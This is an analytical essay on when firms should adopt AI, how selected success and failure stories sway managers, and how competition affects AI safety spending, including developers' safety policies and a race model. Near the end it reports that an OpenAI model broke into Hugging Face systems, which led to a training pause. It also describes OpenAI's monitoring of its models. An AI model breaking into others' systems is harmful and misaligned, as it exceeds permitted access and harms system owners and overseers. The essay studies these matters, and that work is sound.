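In the example, the firm pays for the accident. If the cost falls on outsiders, such as policyholders whose claims a faulty system rejects, the firm has no financial reason to count it. The firm will then use a threshold of 58 instead of 75.6, the threshold when everyone's costs are included.

Suppose L is 65. The firm will adopt now, because adopting now is worth 10 to it and waiting is worth only 6.8. But once the accident cost is included, adopting now is worth 2, and waiting would have been better.

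The firm also counts some losses that are not losses to society. If 45 of the 65 is profit from customers who move to an equally good rival, the rival gains what the firm loses. The loss to society is then 20, which is less than the 27 that waiting is worth. So a firm can be right that delay would hurt it even when adopting early does more harm than good overall.

Firms can also adopt too slowly, because they ignore the benefits to outsiders as well as the harms. Milliou and Petrakis (2009), in *Timing of Technology Adoption and Product Market Competition*, found that firms adopt later than is best for society when their products differ enough. By contrast, Choi and Thum (1997), in *Market Structure and the Timing of Technology Adoption with Network Externalities*, found that in markets with network effects, buyers settle on the existing technology too early, when a better one is on its way.

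In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) studied how fast to adopt a technology like generative AI while society is still learning how much harm it will do. They concluded that adoption should start slowly and speed up. They also found that if the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's power, faster progress is a reason to adopt more slowly.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects that Acemoglu and Lensman assume people learn about harm simply as time passes, as if a laboratory were studying it. If harm shows up only in real use, society learns nothing by waiting. Suppose using AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods but has a 40% chance of also doing damage of 3. Using it in the first period loses 0.2 on average. But if full use reveals whether AI is harmful,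 society can continue only if it is safe. The chance to continue safely is worth 0.54 (0.6 × 1, discounted by 10%), so adopting early is worth 0.34 overall.

That depends on being able to stop. If adoption is permanent, the same choice loses 0.38. Gans finds that limited early use can still be worthwhile in some of these cases because it provides information while putting less at risk.

Testing before deployment can reveal some risks but not others. Knight Capital could have found its faulty trading function by testing it before the market opened, but Zillow could not have learned from a laboratory test how the pandemic would affect house prices. A firm deciding whether to delay for safety should therefore ask what it would do with the extra time, because waiting without testing doesn't reduce the risk.

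Opponents of regulation use the option argument too. *The Value of Waiting*, from the American think tank AEI, argues that lawmakers should wait to see where problems arise before regulating AI. The logic is sound if a bad law would be harder to reverse than the harm it was meant to prevent. But legislatures can amend laws, and some harms are permanent, so the argument can equally support regulating early.

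### Trying early and deploying later

Managers can usually run a small trial first instead of adopting everywhere now or doing nothing for a year. Take the earlier example without the accident cost, and suppose L, the cost of the delay, is 60. Adopting now is worth 10 and waiting is worth 9.1. A trial costs 5, but what staff learn from it halves L to 30. The trial is therefore worth 17.7 (0.5 × 50 ÷ 1.1 − 5), more than either alternative.

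Tewari compares the same three choices when AI models are improving. A firm that deploys now benefits from only part of the later progress, because moving to a better model means redoing some of the work. A firm that runs a pilot builds skills and decides later. The table gives the value of each choice in Tewari's numerical example, where AI's current usefulness is 1.

| Expected usefulness next period | Share of the improvement an early system captures | Deploy now | Pilot | Wait |
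|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 20% | −0.10 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 1.8 | 80% | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 2.4 | 20% | 0.02 | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| 2.4 | 90% | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.16 |

If an early system captures only 20% of the improvement, faster progress favours the pilot, even though it makes AI more valuable. Deploying now is best when the firm can easily replace the model inside its system. For systems that are hard to upgrade, rapid progress may therefore be a reason to delay commitment, contrary to the argument that it requires firms to commit immediately.

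Tewari is a venture investor who may own shares in AI companies, and chose the model's numbers for illustration. In the model, a firm that waits learns nothing from its rivals' experience, which may make pilots look better than they are. Easily upgraded systems also cost no more than others in the model, which makes early deployment look better than it is. The main model leaves out competition, though Tewari notes that a firm that could lose customers during a pilot should deploy sooner.

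A pilot is worth its cost only if the result could change what the firm does next. Tewari recommends deciding in advance which results would lead the firm to deploy the system and which would make it stop. The pilot also has to resemble the real job, which FoxMeyer's simulations of its new software did not.

Some benefits don't appear in a small trial. A factory owner who put one electric motor in an old building would have learned little about a plant designed for electricity. Similarly, an insurer that gives a chatbot to ten clerks and changes nothing else would learn less than if it completely reorganised one branch around the chatbot and left the others unchanged.

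Small trials also miss rare harms. If a system makes a disastrous error once in every 10,000 claims, a trial of 1,000 claims has a 90% chance of including no such error. The insurer would need about 30,000 claims without one to be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 10,000. It could collect them by adding one branch at a time, with staff checking the decisions and the old system available as a backup.

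## Why stories of failed laggards persuade managers

Speakers cite Kodak's failure and audiences find it convincing, although managers don't need the story to compare adopting now, running a trial and waiting. Researchers have tested how much people's decisions change when they see selected examples, and whether news about rivals changes what firms plan to buy.

### Examples that people know are selected

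Lifchits and colleagues described how a writer can choose both the cases and the feature to stress. They also tested whether such examples mislead people who know about the selection. They recruited 1,650 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each participant bet on which of two unnamed founders, a college graduate or a dropout, was more likely to have built a "unicorn", a start-up valued at over $1 billion.

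Before betting, some participants saw a table of five unicorns, each listed with a founder who had graduated. Others saw the same companies listed with founders who had dropped out, and a control group saw no examples. Both tables were possible because every company had founders of both kinds. At Spotify, for example, Martin Lorentzon had graduated and Daniel Ek had not.

Participants who saw examples also read that many unicorns had founders of the opposite kind. They then answered questions to show they understood that the examples had been chosen to fit. The researchers excluded anyone who got these questions wrong or did not acknowledge that the founders in the bet would come from a representative database, which left 1,317 people.

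| Examples seen | People | Bet on the graduate | At least fairly confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Five graduates** | 451 | 87% | 85% |
| **None** | 460 | 47% | 74% |
| **Five dropouts** | 406 | 32% | 78% |

The choice of examples changed the share betting on the graduate by 55 percentage points, although the table showed only that five such founders existed. Lifchits and colleagues' *Supplementary Materials* (2021) report a similar pattern with the excluded participants included.

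Most people also gave reasons for their bets. Among those who offered a causal explanation, 85% of the people who saw examples of graduates explained why a graduate would do better (for example, that finishing college takes persistence), and 59% of the people who saw examples of dropouts explained why a dropout would (for example, that dropouts are more creative). People who had seen no examples offered causal explanations most often. Since people can produce plausible explanations for either side without any data, a plausible account of why slowness made a company fail is weak evidence that it did.

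The bet gave people little reason to think hard. They earned 50 cents for taking part and a $1 bonus if their founder had a unicorn. The researchers set the odds of that at 1 in 500 for both founders, so the bonus was worth a fifth of a cent on average. A board deciding whether to spend $50 million has more at stake and can ask for more information. A choice between two options can also make a slight change of mind look large, but people's confidence shifted too. On a scale from −100 (certain of the dropout) to 100 (certain of the graduate), people who saw dropouts averaged −21 and those who saw graduates averaged 45.

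In other ways the experiment was a mild version of what managers hear. Participants saw names in a table with a warning attached, while a conference speaker tells a dramatic story and usually gives no warning. But the experiment used only examples of success, and Kodak and Blockbuster are failures. It can't show whether listeners might find failures more frightening or might find it easier to believe that their own company is different.

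### Why going first sounds right

Many listeners already believe that going first gives a firm an advantage. In *Believing in First Mover Advantage*, the marketing researcher Lisa Bolton examined where this belief comes from. Her studies are about firms entering new markets, so they apply more directly to the Blockbuster story than to an insurer buying software.

Bolton counted phrases in articles published between 1985 and 2002. In five leading business publications, 61% of the articles that mentioned a "first mover" used the phrase "first mover advantage". The figure was 67% in the 50 largest American newspapers, but only 25% and 31% in two databases of academic journals. Part of the gap is a difference in vocabulary, since academics also wrote of a "pioneering advantage", a phrase that never appeared in the newspapers or business publications. The five business publications mentioned first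 movers in 150 articles and second movers in only four.

Bolton analysed a survey on Forbes.com in which 4,819 managers said how far they agreed that the first mover in a new market has a significant advantage. The average answer was 4.71 on a scale from 1 to 7, which is mild agreement. Managers who read more business magazines agreed more strongly. The magazines may have persuaded them, or managers who already believed in a first-mover advantage may have chosen to read more of them.

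In the experiments, participants read about two firms, one of which would launch a new product six months to a year before the other. They estimated how the two would divide the market or the profits. The table shows what participants did or read before estimating and the average share they gave the firm launching first.

| Participants | Before the estimate | First firm's share |
|---|---|---|
| **128 Americans** | Described American culture | 68% |
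| | Described Chinese culture | 63% |
| | Nothing | 60% |
| **85 students** | Listed cases where going first helps | 59% |
| | Listed cases where going first hurts | 63% |
| | Nothing | 61% |
| **94 students** | Read that playing first wins at curling | 63% |
| | Read that playing second wins at curling | 57% |
| | Read about curling captains | 62% |
| **118 students** | Listed examples of going first helping | 61% |
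| | Listed examples of going first hurting | 59% |
| | Listed reasons why going first helps | 60% |
| | Listed reasons why going first hurts | 55% |

No group gave the first firm less than half. Thinking up counterexamples made no clear difference, but listing reasons against going first lowered the estimate to what Bolton describes as neutral. In another experiment, with 208 students, estimates also became roughly neutral when Bolton called the later firm a "rapid responder". Managers who know the phrase "first-mover advantage" may lack an equally familiar name for the opposite strategy.

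Bolton also tested 85 members of the American Marketing Association, who had worked on an average of 13 new products. Of those who first wrote about cases where going first had hurt, 53% chose to invest in the first mover, compared with 81% of the others. When Bolton asked for examples of both success and failure, the marketers' answers were about as positive as when they had to write only about successes.

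These samples were small. Just 17 marketers wrote only about failures, partly because a programming error lost some of the data. In the experiment with 85 students, the groups were so small that a real difference of ten percentage points would show up only about half the time. Counterexamples may therefore work better than the results suggest.

It is also unclear how wrong the students were. Glen Urban and colleagues found in 1986 that the second brand in a market had about 71% of the pioneer's share, so a pioneer with one competitor would have about 59% of the market. Students with no business experience guessed about 60%. The 1986 estimate came from surviving brands, so it probably overstates the pioneer's advantage, but it was the standard finding for years. Research on pioneers is mixed enough that a neutral view is reasonable, and people who came away convinced that going second is better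 would have replaced one doubtful belief with another.

### How copying can spread a useless practice

When many managers act on success stories, they can start a wave of adoption that itself looks like evidence that the technology works. *In search of excellence* (Strang and Macy, 2001) modelled firms that copy their most successful peers when disappointed with their own results. In the simulations, even worthless practices spread in waves.

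A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose 10 of 100 firms use a practice that does nothing, and luck alone decides how well each firm does. Every year, the 50 firms with the worst results copy the top performer, starting the practice if the top performer uses it and dropping it if not. In the first year, there is a 90% chance that the top performer is not a user, in which case the practice dwindles. If the top performer is a user, about 45 firms adopt the practice at once, bringing the total to 55. The next year's top performer is then more likely than not to be a user. If it is, the total rises to about 78. If not, about half the users drop the practice.

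The firms in this example copy a real success, and later observers are likely to write about the practices that took off and overlook those that dwindled. Neither group is foolish or dishonest. In Hirshleifer and Plotkin's model, managers hear about too few failures, whereas here the disappointed firms look only at the winner, even though they could know every other firm's results.

*In search of the Èlite* (Strang and Still, 2004) compared the model with the accounts of managers in benchmarking teams, whose job was to study other companies' methods. The managers did look for solutions to problems and relied heavily on success stories. They also paid close attention to prestigious companies, a factor the model had left out, so Strang and Still revised it. *A contingency perspective on imitation strategies* (Posen et al., 2020) models firms that copy the practices that leaders have in common.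 Under some conditions this can also spread bad practices, though it seems safer than copying one winner.

AI is far from worthless, and Strang and Macy found that waves of adoption were most robust for practices that helped a little. Their model is a reason to treat the number of rivals using AI as weak evidence that it works. The number would be more informative if each rival had tested AI for itself, because each adoption would then be separate evidence.

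### Whether news about rivals changes firms' plans

*The Innovation Race* (Cullen, Faia and colleagues, 2025) tested how real companies react to their rivals, which experiments with students and simulated firms can't show. In a Bank of Italy survey of firms with at least 20 employees, about 3,000 firms estimated what share of similar companies used AI or robots. The researchers then told a random half of them the actual share among firms of the same size and sector, calculated from the previous year's survey. Afterward, all the firms said what they expected their competitors to be using by 2027, and what they planned to use themselves.

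Firms underestimated the true figure by about 25 percentage points on average, and 93% underestimated it by at least 2.5 points. Those that received the true figure raised their forecast of competitors' adoption from 19% to 27%. The table shows the effect on their own plans.

| Planned use by 2027 | Without information | Effect of information |
|---|---|---|
| **Robots** | 38% | +6.7 points |
| **Predictive AI** | 48% | +2.1 points |
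| **Generative AI** | 52% | −0.2 points |

Only the effect on robots was statistically significant. Cullen and colleagues estimate that a firm became 0.7 percentage points more likely to plan for robots for each additional percentage point in the share of competitors it expected to adopt. Because the study tested three technologies, one result with a p-value of 0.029 is suggestive but not conclusive. The results for AI do not prove that firms ignored their rivals, because the data are consistent with increases of up to 7.4 points for predictive AI and 5.1 for generative AI. The information also combined AI and robots in a single figure, so a firm could not tell which its competitors were using.

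The firms that received no information expected only 19% of similar companies to use AI or robots by 2027, but about half planned to use AI themselves. Many of them must have thought they would be ahead of most of their competitors, so their plans probably didn't come from a belief that everyone else already had AI.

A larger study has since found a clear effect on plans to invest in AI. For *Innovation without borders?*, Baumann, Cullen and colleagues ran a similar experiment in late 2025 with 3,316 firms in 12 euro-area countries, through a survey by the European Central Bank and the European Commission. Half the firms learned how many similar companies had invested in AI, both in their own country and in Germany, France and Italy. Those firms then planned to devote 10.1% of their investment over the next year to AI, compared with 8.3% in the control group.

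The two studies may have found different results because they measured different things. The Italian firms said whether they would use AI at all, and about half already intended to. A firm that had decided to try AI could respond to news about competitors by spending more on it without changing its yes-or-no answer.

Most firms in the larger study had also underestimated how many competitors were investing. Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026) reports a share of around 80% and an average gap of about 18 points, while Baumann and colleagues give 14 points for domestic competitors in one place and over 20 in another. Only news about companies in the same country affected spending. Firms also believed the foreign figures and adjusted their forecasts, but did not change their own plans.

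Neither experiment isolates the effect of fear. A firm that learns its rivals have bought robots may worry about losing customers, or conclude that robots must be useful if so many similar firms have bought them. In the larger study, firms responded more strongly in less concentrated markets, as we would expect if competition mattered. In Italy the effect was no weaker in concentrated markets, which suggests that firms were also learning about the technology.

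Both studies measured plans, but Menkhoff followed German firms for a year in *Belief Updating and AI Adoption* (2025). According to the trial's registration, Menkhoff's *Firms' AI Adoption* (2024), some firms received evidence that generative AI raises productivity, and others learned how many firms in their industry had adopted AI. A year later, firms whose beliefs had shifted were more likely to be using AI, provided the survey respondent had a lot of decision-making authority. But firms that had not yet adopted AI became more optimistic about their own business after learning about their competitors' adoption, which is hard to reconcile with fear of being left behind.

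In all three experiments, researchers gave firms accurate figures, so a firm that changed its plans was responding to better information. The results show that firms consider their rivals when planning real investments, and speakers can appeal to that concern. But because the researchers didn't tell firms about failed companies such as Kodak, the results don't show how much such a story adds.

### What chief executives say about falling behind

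In a survey of 2,000 chief executives in 33 countries, 64% acknowledged that the risk of falling behind led them to invest in "some technologies" before they clearly understood what those technologies were worth (IBM, 2025). IBM carried out the survey with the research firm Oxford Economics between February and April 2025.

The wording covers any technology, so the figure doesn't mean that 64% bought AI out of fear. It also doesn't show how much they spent this way, since an executive could agree after hurriedly buying one cheap subscription or after rebuilding the whole company. Agreeing doesn't necessarily show bad judgement either, because a firm can sensibly pay for a small trial *because* it does not yet know what a technology is worth.

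Only 37% of the same chief executives said it was better to be "fast and wrong" than "right and slow" when adopting technology. Half said that rapid investment had left their organisation with disconnected systems. They said only 25% of their AI projects had delivered the expected return in recent years, yet they expected the growth rate of their AI investment to more than double over the next two years.

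The survey and the experiments are more compatible than they first appear. The chief executives described a general fear, while the experiments tested the effect of one additional fact about competitors. A manager who already assumes that AI is unavoidable may respond much the same whether told that 20% or 40% of similar firms use it. But people are also poor judges of what influences them, and executives may find it easier to blame a disappointing project on fear of falling behind than on a bad choice.

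### Who gains from telling the stories

IBM's vice chairman, Gary Cohn, wrote in the foreword to the IBM study that leaders who aren't using AI are "making a conscious business decision not to compete". Yet three quarters of the AI projects in the survey had fallen short of expectations. IBM sells AI and consulting, and a vendor can report such results honestly and still conclude that customers should buy more, because it earns money from a project whether or not the customer does.

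Consultants gain in a similar way, but they need not be cynical. In *Coevolution in Management Fashion*, Strang, David and Akhlaghpour modelled consultants who, like their clients, copy whichever of their peers is doing best. On this view, a consultant who recommends the latest technique may be as impressed by the success stories as the client is, so managers can't tell whether the advice is good by checking whether the consultant is sincere.

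Managers inside the company can also benefit from adopting popular techniques. Staw and Epstein (2000) described how business writers and consultants promoted techniques such as total quality management by pointing to the prestigious organisations that used them. They found that companies associated with these techniques were more admired and paid their chief executives more, but performed no better. Wang later found much the same for fashionable information technology, except that performance improved by the third year.

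Following the crowd also protects a manager's reputation. In 1990 the economists David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein modelled managers who want to appear competent. In their model, losing money on a project hurts a manager's reputation less if everyone else tried it too, because the loss looks like bad luck rather than incompetence. A chief executive who buys AI along with the rest of the industry can share the blame if it disappoints, but one who waits and turns out to be wrong may become a cautionary example like Kodak. Hurrying can therefore be rational for the executive even when shareholders would do better if the company waited.

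Institutions that publicise research can also add a warning. In *Competing in the Dark*, the Harvard Business School AI Institute summarised the Italian experiment under a line about firms losing "a game of catch-up" without knowing it, and told executives they might be "systematically underinvesting". UCLA Anderson Review wrote that learning your company is a "luddite" in its field seems to be a great motivator. Cullen and colleagues had themselves suggested that firms' misjudgements could lead to underinvestment. But their experiment did not measure whether robots or AI made any firm more profitable, so it could not show whether the firms were investing too little. The Harvard summary did correctly predict that firms would respond to their competitors' use of AI as they had to their use of robots.

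People who advise caution also have incentives. A manager who dislikes change can cite the claim that 95% of AI pilots fail, and a consultant can sell a review of AI risks as easily as an AI strategy. They have less to spend on publicity than the companies that sell AI, but they can choose their examples just as selectively.

### Correcting the bias

Telling people that the examples were selected is not enough to stop the examples from influencing them. Everyone in the main analysis by Lifchits and colleagues had acknowledged the selection minutes before betting, and the examples still swayed them.

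Asking people to think about the missing cases seems to work better. Lifchits and colleagues cite studies in which such prompts reduced the bias. In one, published in 2018, Jordan Tong and colleagues gave students sales figures for a shop that sometimes ran out of stock. On those days sales were lower than demand, and people who see only sales tend to underestimate demand. When the students wrote down their own estimate of demand for each day, including the days when stock ran out, their forecasts became more accurate. Similarly, a board that has just heard about Blockbuster could write down how many other firms were equally slow and what happened to them. Nobody has shown that this works for stories about laggards, but it takes little effort to try.

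Bolton's results suggest that whoever runs the meeting should supply the counterexamples. Students who had to think of their own examples of first movers that failed did not lower their estimates, but those who read an example from curling lowered theirs slightly (p = 0.06). Participants who found such examples easier to remember also lowered their estimates more. Bolton recommends teaching managers about first movers that failed and appointing someone in the company to argue the other side. He also recommends weighing the reasons for and against moving first in a particular market, since reasons were more balanced than analogies.

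Counterexamples are themselves selected, however, so they may leave a board suitably unsure but can't tell it what to do.

Bolton also cites research by Ian Skurnik and colleagues in which warning people that a claim was false sometimes made them believe it more, because repetition had made it familiar. Later researchers have mostly failed to reproduce this effect, so critics of the Kodak story can still mention Kodak.

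Firms do respond to statistics. The Italian firms based their revised estimates about one quarter on the new figure and three quarters on their earlier guess. Firms in the larger European study gave the new figure about a third of the weight. A single number in a questionnaire changed the views of people who knew their industry well. Cullen and colleagues propose that governments run information campaigns about how many firms use new technologies, which would be cheap compared with subsidies.

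Such a campaign would correct managers' mistaken beliefs about how many of their competitors had bought AI. But without information on how many had gained from it, managers could take its popularity as proof of its value. A better campaign would use a register that tracked both adopters and non-adopters.

A company can start with a rough check of its own industry. One employee lists the 30 largest firms in 2000, and another, without looking up what became of them, finds out when each began selling online. They add the outcomes last. Thirty firms are too few for a reliable failure rate, but the list would include any that were slow to sell online and survived.

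## How fear of falling behind affects spending on AI safety

No published study appears to have tested whether stories about Kodak or Blockbuster change what a company spends on AI safety. The evidence is about competition in general and includes surveys, leaked messages, company safety policies, a mathematical model and an experiment with human players. Safety spending here means the money, staff, computing power and time used for testing, monitoring and limiting harm from AI, including launch delays for that purpose.

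Fear of falling behind rivals could reduce safety spending. Managers may count the cost of a delay but not the cost of an accident, or set a launch date and shorten the tests to meet it. An AI company may also let its safeguards depend on what its rivals do.

### The business case at a company that uses AI

Suppose an insurer can launch an AI claims system now or test it for two more months. The tests would cost $200,000 and each month of delay would cost $500,000 in lost savings, for a total of $1.2 million. Testing would cut the chance of a serious fault, which would cost $20 million, from 10% to 2%. That saves $1.6 million on average, which is more than the testing costs, so it is worth doing.

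The insurer can use its wage bill to forecast the savings it would lose through delay, but it may have no estimate of the fault's cost. If managers leave that cost out of the business case, testing looks like a loss of $1.2 million. The insurer may also decide against testing when the cost is included. If policyholders bear half of it, testing saves the insurer only $0.8 million, which is less than the $1.2 million combined cost of the tests and the delay.

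The argument that late adopters fail can inflate the estimated cost of safety testing. A director who has just heard about Kodak might assume a 0.1% chance that a two-month delay will destroy the company. If the company is worth $5 billion, that adds $5 million to the cost of a two-month test. If removing the fault completely would save only $2 million, no such test would be worth its cost. But Kodak went bankrupt 37 years after one of its engineers built a digital camera, so its history can't be used to estimate the effect of a two-month delay.

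### Losses and budgets at companies that use AI

Surveys suggest that losses from AI are common, but their sponsors often sell services meant to prevent those losses. EY, which advises companies on AI governance, surveyed 975 executives in 2025 at companies with annual revenue above $1 billion. It reported that 99% of the companies had lost money because of AI-related risks and 64% had lost more than $1 million. The average loss was about $4.4 million, which is less than half a percent of annual revenue even for the smallest companies in the survey. A board could reasonably accept that loss in exchange for faster adoption, provided that the figure includes the worst accidents and that outsiders don't bear most of the harm.

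The figure was lower in McKinsey's 2025 survey, where 51% of respondents whose organisations used AI had seen at least one negative consequence, most often from inaccurate output. The two surveys covered different people and different kinds of harm, so neither provides a reliable rate of AI accidents.

IBM's 2025 study of data breaches included only organisations that had suffered one. The Ponemon Institute, which carried out the study, examined 600 of them. Of the 13% that reported a breach involving their AI systems, 97% lacked proper controls on access to those systems. Organisations without a breach may have lacked such controls just as often, so the figure may be a weaker reason to buy security products, which IBM sells, than it seems.

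Some evidence also suggests that haste is not shrinking these budgets. In a 2025 survey by OneTrust, which sells governance software, 1,250 technology managers expected their governance budgets to grow by an average of 24%. But governance spending can grow and still shrink relative to AI spending. If a company spends 5% as much on governance as on AI, then raises governance spending by 24% and AI spending by 50%, the proportion falls to about 4%. None of these surveys shows whether companies that feared falling behind their rivals spent less on safety than companies that did not.

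### Launch dates at companies that build AI

The best-documented examples of haste at AI developers come from early 2023, when Microsoft and Google raced to release chatbots after the success of ChatGPT. The New York Times reported that Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, had e-mailed colleagues that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things they could fix later. He argued that when the industry shifts to a new technology, the first company to launch "is the long-term winner just because they got started first".

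This is the closest any known message comes to linking a historical claim about winners with a decision about safety. The claim concerns first-mover advantage rather than the failure of late adopters, and the historical record does not support it in that form. Only four of the 36 market pioneers that Golder and Tellis identified still led their markets. Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023, before Google had released one to the public, but Bloomberg reported that Bing's share of the world search market rose by less than one percentage point that year, to 3.4%.

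In February 2023, a Google employee wrote in an internal discussion that the company's chatbot, Bard, was "worse than useless: please do not launch". Google released it the next month, calling it an experiment. According to Bloomberg, the head of Google's AI governance group overruled reviewers who thought Bard was not ready. She said she had added to their list of risks and passed it to senior managers, who made the decision. These messages reached the press because some employees objected, so they overrepresent launches that staff considered reckless.

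The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that testers had six months with GPT-4 but only days with some newer models. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI answered that it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it. Automation can save time on tests that people already know how to run, but it is less likely to replace two months of looking for abilities that nobody expected.

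### Deadlines and money in other industries

Drug regulation provides a measured example of how deadlines can affect safety. A 1992 law gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) target dates for deciding on new drugs. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that the agency approved many drugs in the last two months before their deadlines. The odds that a manufacturer would later withdraw a drug for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for these drugs as for those approved at other times. Few drugs were withdrawn, so the estimate was imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8).

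FDA staff disputed the data and found no clear link in their own analysis. Carpenter and colleagues corrected some errors and stood by their conclusion. Even if that conclusion is right, faster review also gave patients earlier access to useful drugs, and a full assessment would have to count both effects. The comparison with AI is closest when a company fixes a launch date before it knows the test results.

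In a 1990 study of 35 American airlines from 1957 to 1986, Nancy Rose found that lower profits were followed by higher accident rates, especially at smaller airlines. This fits the idea that firms spend less on safety when they fall behind, though poor management could also cause both low profits and accidents.

Accident rates continued to fall after the United States stopped controlling airline fares and routes in 1978, even though airlines competed much harder. The government had kept its safety rules, which applied to every carrier, so no airline could gain an advantage by skipping required maintenance.

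### How much AI developers spend on safety

Developers publish few figures that would show whether competition has reduced their safety spending. Microsoft provided some for 2023, the year of Schillace's e-mail. In March, according to the newsletter Platformer, it laid off the last seven members of a team that worked on ethics in product design and once had about 30 people. An executive had told the team that the pressure to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly was "very, very high". In May, Microsoft announced that nearly 350 employees worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full-time. By the end of the year the total had passed 400, so the layoffs did not reflect the overall trend in staffing.

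In July 2023, OpenAI promised a new safety research team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that it never received that much. By then, OpenAI had disbanded the team, and its co-leader, Jan Leike, had resigned, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

The other figure comes from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which estimates that monitoring the company's models for dangerous behaviour takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Detectors inspect every piece of text the models generate and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes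 of a critical alert. The 20% figure is considerable, but it leaves out research, outside testing and delays. It is also a proportion of the monitored activity rather than of everything OpenAI runs, so it can't show whether the company eventually kept its 2023 promise.

In August 2026 OpenAI also announced a delay. For two weeks it had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing well, on the models it was preparing to release. Its largest planned run of this kind remained on hold. One of its models had broken into systems at the AI company Hugging Face, and another, Astra, had shown signs of reaching the level of hacking ability that OpenAI classes as "Critical". Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused aspects of development over safety concerns,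 and that its own policy had committed it to pausing at that level. A company can therefore keep to a safety rule it wrote in advance while competing with rivals, at least for a while.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

The safety policies of OpenAI and Anthropic both contain clauses about competitors. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, if another developer releases a system with dangerous abilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires for that kind of risk. It must first confirm the other developer's release, judge that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change. Its safeguards must also remain stronger than the other developer's.

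Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause when OpenAI published it. Its conditions prevent two careful companies from using each other as an excuse, since neither may act until someone else has released a dangerous system without comparable protection. But they allow the least careful developer to set the minimum. OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that the framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks, and in August announced plans to revise the framework.

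Lowering safeguards can add risk even when a rival is already careless, depending on the kind of harm. Suppose the rival's system has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, OpenAI's has a 1% chance, and the two risks are independent. If OpenAI relaxes its safeguards and its own risk rises to 5%, the chance of at least one disaster rises from 10.9% to 14.5%. That increase of 3.6 percentage points is almost as large as the 4-point increase there would be with no rival. The clause makes more sense if the dangers overlap, for example if a criminal whom OpenAI turned away would use the rival's model for the same attack.

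Anthropic has gone further in making its commitments depend on others. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that, from the first version, this meant pausing if the safeguards were not ready in time. Anthropic replaced the policy in February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

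Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, attributes the change to a "collective action problem". If one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and work for the public benefit. Anthropic therefore separates its own plans from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It still commits to certain steps, depending on its competitors.

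| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| **It has a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor soon will** | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| **All competitors with such models have strong safety measures** | Match or exceed them, and delay until it does |
| **A competitor has a better safeguard that would cost Anthropic no more to adopt** | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

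"Highly capable" means roughly that the model could replace Anthropic's researchers and engineers, or that AI is dramatically speeding up AI progress. The table contains no commitment for a close race against careless competitors, which is what people who fear falling behind usually have in mind. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too. If it decides to go ahead mainly because other developers' systems are dangerous anyway, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve the risk report.

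Anthropic's reasoning resembles the laggard argument, since in both the slow company loses its place to faster ones. But Anthropic is making a prediction about the risk to society, and concedes that the situation "has not yet arisen". The prediction is plausible for a pause of several years, but applying it to a pause of a few weeks would require evidence that a developer loses its ability to do safety research that quickly. Anthropic also acknowledges a more ordinary pressure, saying that safety work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

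### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a model of several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI to examine how strong the pressure to keep up could become.

Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

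A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, so all of them choose the same level of safety. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/μ. However, it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε, which costs it ε/n. Teams keep cutting safety until the gain no longer exceeds the cost, which happens at

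s = μ/(en)

or at complete safety, if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If e is only 0.5, both choose complete safety.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. The table gives the chance of disaster when μ = 1, calculated from their formulas.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
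|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, e = 0.5** | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| **Two teams, e = 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **Five teams, e = 0.5** | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| **Five teams, e = 1** | 80% | 83% | 83% |

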